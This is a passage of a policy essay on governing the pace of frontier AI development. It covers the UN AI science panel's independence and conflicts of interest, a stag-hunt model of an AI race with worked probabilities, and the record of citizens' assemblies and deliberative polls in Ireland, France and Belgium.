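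That is a bold conclusion for a panel that is supposed to separate what scientists know from what they suspect. Bengio drew this distinction in September, when he said in the Straits Times article *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* that experts still disagree about what can only be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence. Another panel member, Joelle Barral, said in the same article that "investing in fear is not that helpful". A brief takes weeks instead of a year, so its writers have less time to work out which colleagues disagree and why.

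Governments may also try to control what a panel finds. The Oxford proposal would let the political council change a report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed. A single government couldn't block a sentence, as it can at the IPCC, but a large enough bloc could rewrite one. The AI safety report avoids this problem by giving its writers the last word, but that means a government that dislikes the report never agreed to it. UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reports that the UN's Amandeep Gill, when asked whether such a mixed UN panel could agree on anything, replied that scientists had worked together even during the Cold War.

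Choosing members causes the most trouble. Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which builds the systems the panel assesses. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) also claims that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Policy Press says more cautiously that such ties don't prove capture but do call for a detailed public list of each member's interests. It would be hard to find 40 people who understand advanced AI and have never worked with or taken money from anyone in the industry. A list would at least let readers see whether the members with ties to a company are the ones defending it.

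### An assembly to set the pace

Scientific evidence alone cannot determine how many months of delayed cures a smaller chance of catastrophe is worth. In 2023, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and two colleagues argued in Fortune for choosing citizens at random to help govern AI. In September 2026, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a citizens' assembly specifically on the pace of AI development. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

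In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) start by explaining why companies and countries don't slow down even when their leaders want to. They compare the situation to a *stag hunt*, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare.

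With two countries and invented numbers, the benefit to one of them might look like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 3 |

Slowing down is the better choice only if the country thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, because 0.75 × 4 = 3. If it thinks the likelihood is only 60%, it will race.

Landemore and Tang think verification and a witness that all sides find credible could supply the missing trust. Suppose a country puts the chance that its rival will keep its word at 60%, and a witness clears 95% of rivals that keep their word and 20% of those that cheat. A favourable report raises the chance to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.08), or about 88%, which makes slowing down the better choice. But if the country suspects that the witness favours its rival and would clear 80% of cheats, the same report raises the chance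 only to 64%, and the country keeps racing. This is why Landemore and Tang don't think a rival government can be reassured by evaluators whom the companies engage and who judge them by the companies' own thresholds.

The argument is weak because some of the hunters may prefer the hare. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes this would value a lead over a rival that has slowed down at, say, 6 instead of 3. That player should then race whatever the rival does, and no witness can change that. Before anyone can solve the problem of trust, the players have to agree that winning the race is worth less than a shared slowdown, which depends on how dangerous they think AI is.

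An assembly also seems better suited to choosing a pace of development than to checking whether developers keep to it. Members chosen by lottery can't inspect a training run, so they would have to rely on evaluators for that. But they could choose the evaluators and decide what would count as a breach.

### How much people change their minds

Hendrix compares five American polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls used different wording, and Democrats were more worried than Republicans. Most people answer such polls without having studied the issue, so their answers might change if they had time to hear both sides.

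A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of people before and after they read briefing papers, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, who developed the method, and his colleagues at Stanford used it in 2019 with 523 American voters, and also surveyed 844 people who did not attend. Over a long weekend, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%.

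These shifts are far larger than those in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where the median concerned participant moved by five percentage points in eight weeks. The voters had probably thought much less about bonds for babies than the forecasters had about extinction, and they had no public position to defend. This makes ordinary citizens easier to persuade, whether the evidence is good or bad.

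Organisers have used similar methods on AI, but mostly for narrower questions. With Stanford's help, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024 it held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes these forums as proof that public deliberation can work on a large scale. She reports how many people took part but not how many changed their minds. The topics she lists, such as what chatbots should disclose and how long they should keep data, are quite different from the question of whether anybody should build stronger models.

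### Whether governments listened

Citizens' assemblies have become common, and the OECD had counted almost 600 by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. Ireland has the best-known successes. In 2013, 79% of a convention of citizens and politicians backed same-sex marriage, and two years later 62% of voters approved it in a referendum. In 2017, 64% of an assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66% of voters then removed the constitutional ban. But in 2024, 68% and 74% of voters rejected two amendments that followed another assembly. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so it isn't clear whether voters disliked the assembly's proposals or the government's versions.

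It can be hard even to establish whether a government has acted on a citizens' assembly's proposals. France's climate convention of 150 citizens produced 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for governing by such assemblies, says that more than 60% are now policy. The environmental news site Reporterre put the figure at about 10% in 2021. Some laws have passed since then, but much of the difference depends on whether weakened versions of proposals are counted. The citizens gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

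Belgium has gone furthest in making assemblies permanent. Its German-speaking region has had a standing citizens' council since 2019, and in Brussels 45 citizens and 15 members of parliament work on proposals together. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) reports that even there, elected politicians usually decide what to adopt. Most of the organisers interviewed for it approve, because they want to give people a stronger voice without replacing parliament.

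### What an assembly could decide about AI

Critics of assemblies doubt that ordinary people can understand AI well enough. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* responds that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and that these decisions don't normally require them to diagnose a technical incident.

But an assembly would still need an estimate of the risk, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. It could avoid choosing one by deciding how long a delay it would accept for a given reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose its members would accept a one-month delay for a cut of 0.1 percentage points and a two-year delay for a cut of five points. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration put the risk at 0.12%, so on that view a delay much longer than a month could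 not be worthwhile. The median concerned participant put it at 20%, and might well think that two years of safety research would cut it by five points. Both could accept the assembly's trade-off and still disagree about how long the delay should be.

Whoever sets the question can influence the answer. The French government had already set the target of cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and asked citizens only how to reach it fairly. An assembly asked how fast companies should advance can't easily answer that they should stop, as Sanders and Casar want. The Minnesota farmers refused a science court for a similar reason. Meta's forums have the same weakness, because Meta ran them and its own products were under discussion.

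One safeguard would be to let people who want opposite policies approve the question, the briefing papers and the list of witnesses. Another would be to run several assemblies at once with different organisers, which would also show how much the results depend on who happens to be selected. If 60% of a country favours a slowdown, a random group of 100 people will usually contain between 50 and 70 who do, so one group might be evenly split while another has a large majority. The people who accept an invitation may also differ from those who refuse it.

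An assembly that avoids these faults still has no power of its own. Landemore's August essay proposes a global constitution for AI, which would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and anyone who ignored it would damage their reputation. She concedes that many countries that signed the declaration violate it daily. Such norms can also take decades to gain force, and companies racing to develop AI can't wait that long.

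She also worries that a full assembly, with national ones feeding into a global one, could take years. She suggests starting with a consultation run by the companies' own AI models, which could produce a draft within months, followed by a live online discussion among citizens and then the assemblies. The first stage would be fast because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI already reach around a billion people each. But the companies would do the summarising, whereas her September proposal requires independence from them. She acknowledges the risk, citing an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in the countries it compared.

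Frazier (2026) proposes a more enforceable plan in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would train for three months, serve for two years, and select three model constitutions, the documents that tell an AI system how to behave. Companies that ignored the choice would lose federal contracts. The plan concerns how AI behaves, but a government could use its purchasing power in the same way to reward companies that keep to an agreed pace, though it would have no reason to do so if it opposed a slowdown.

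The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers focus too much on small, convened groups and should study the lasting publics that shape politics. A hundred people may change their minds over several weekends, but the millions who didn't attend heard none of the evidence. In Ireland, a referendum campaign gave the rest of the public a chance to hear it, but a global assembly would have no such campaign.

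A more modest plan, one of five designs in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), would connect the two kinds of institution by having regional panels of citizens respond to a scientific report before governments meet to discuss it. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to add this kind of public deliberation to the UN's talks. The next opportunity is in May 2027, when governments will meet in New York and have the UN panel's next annual report to consider.
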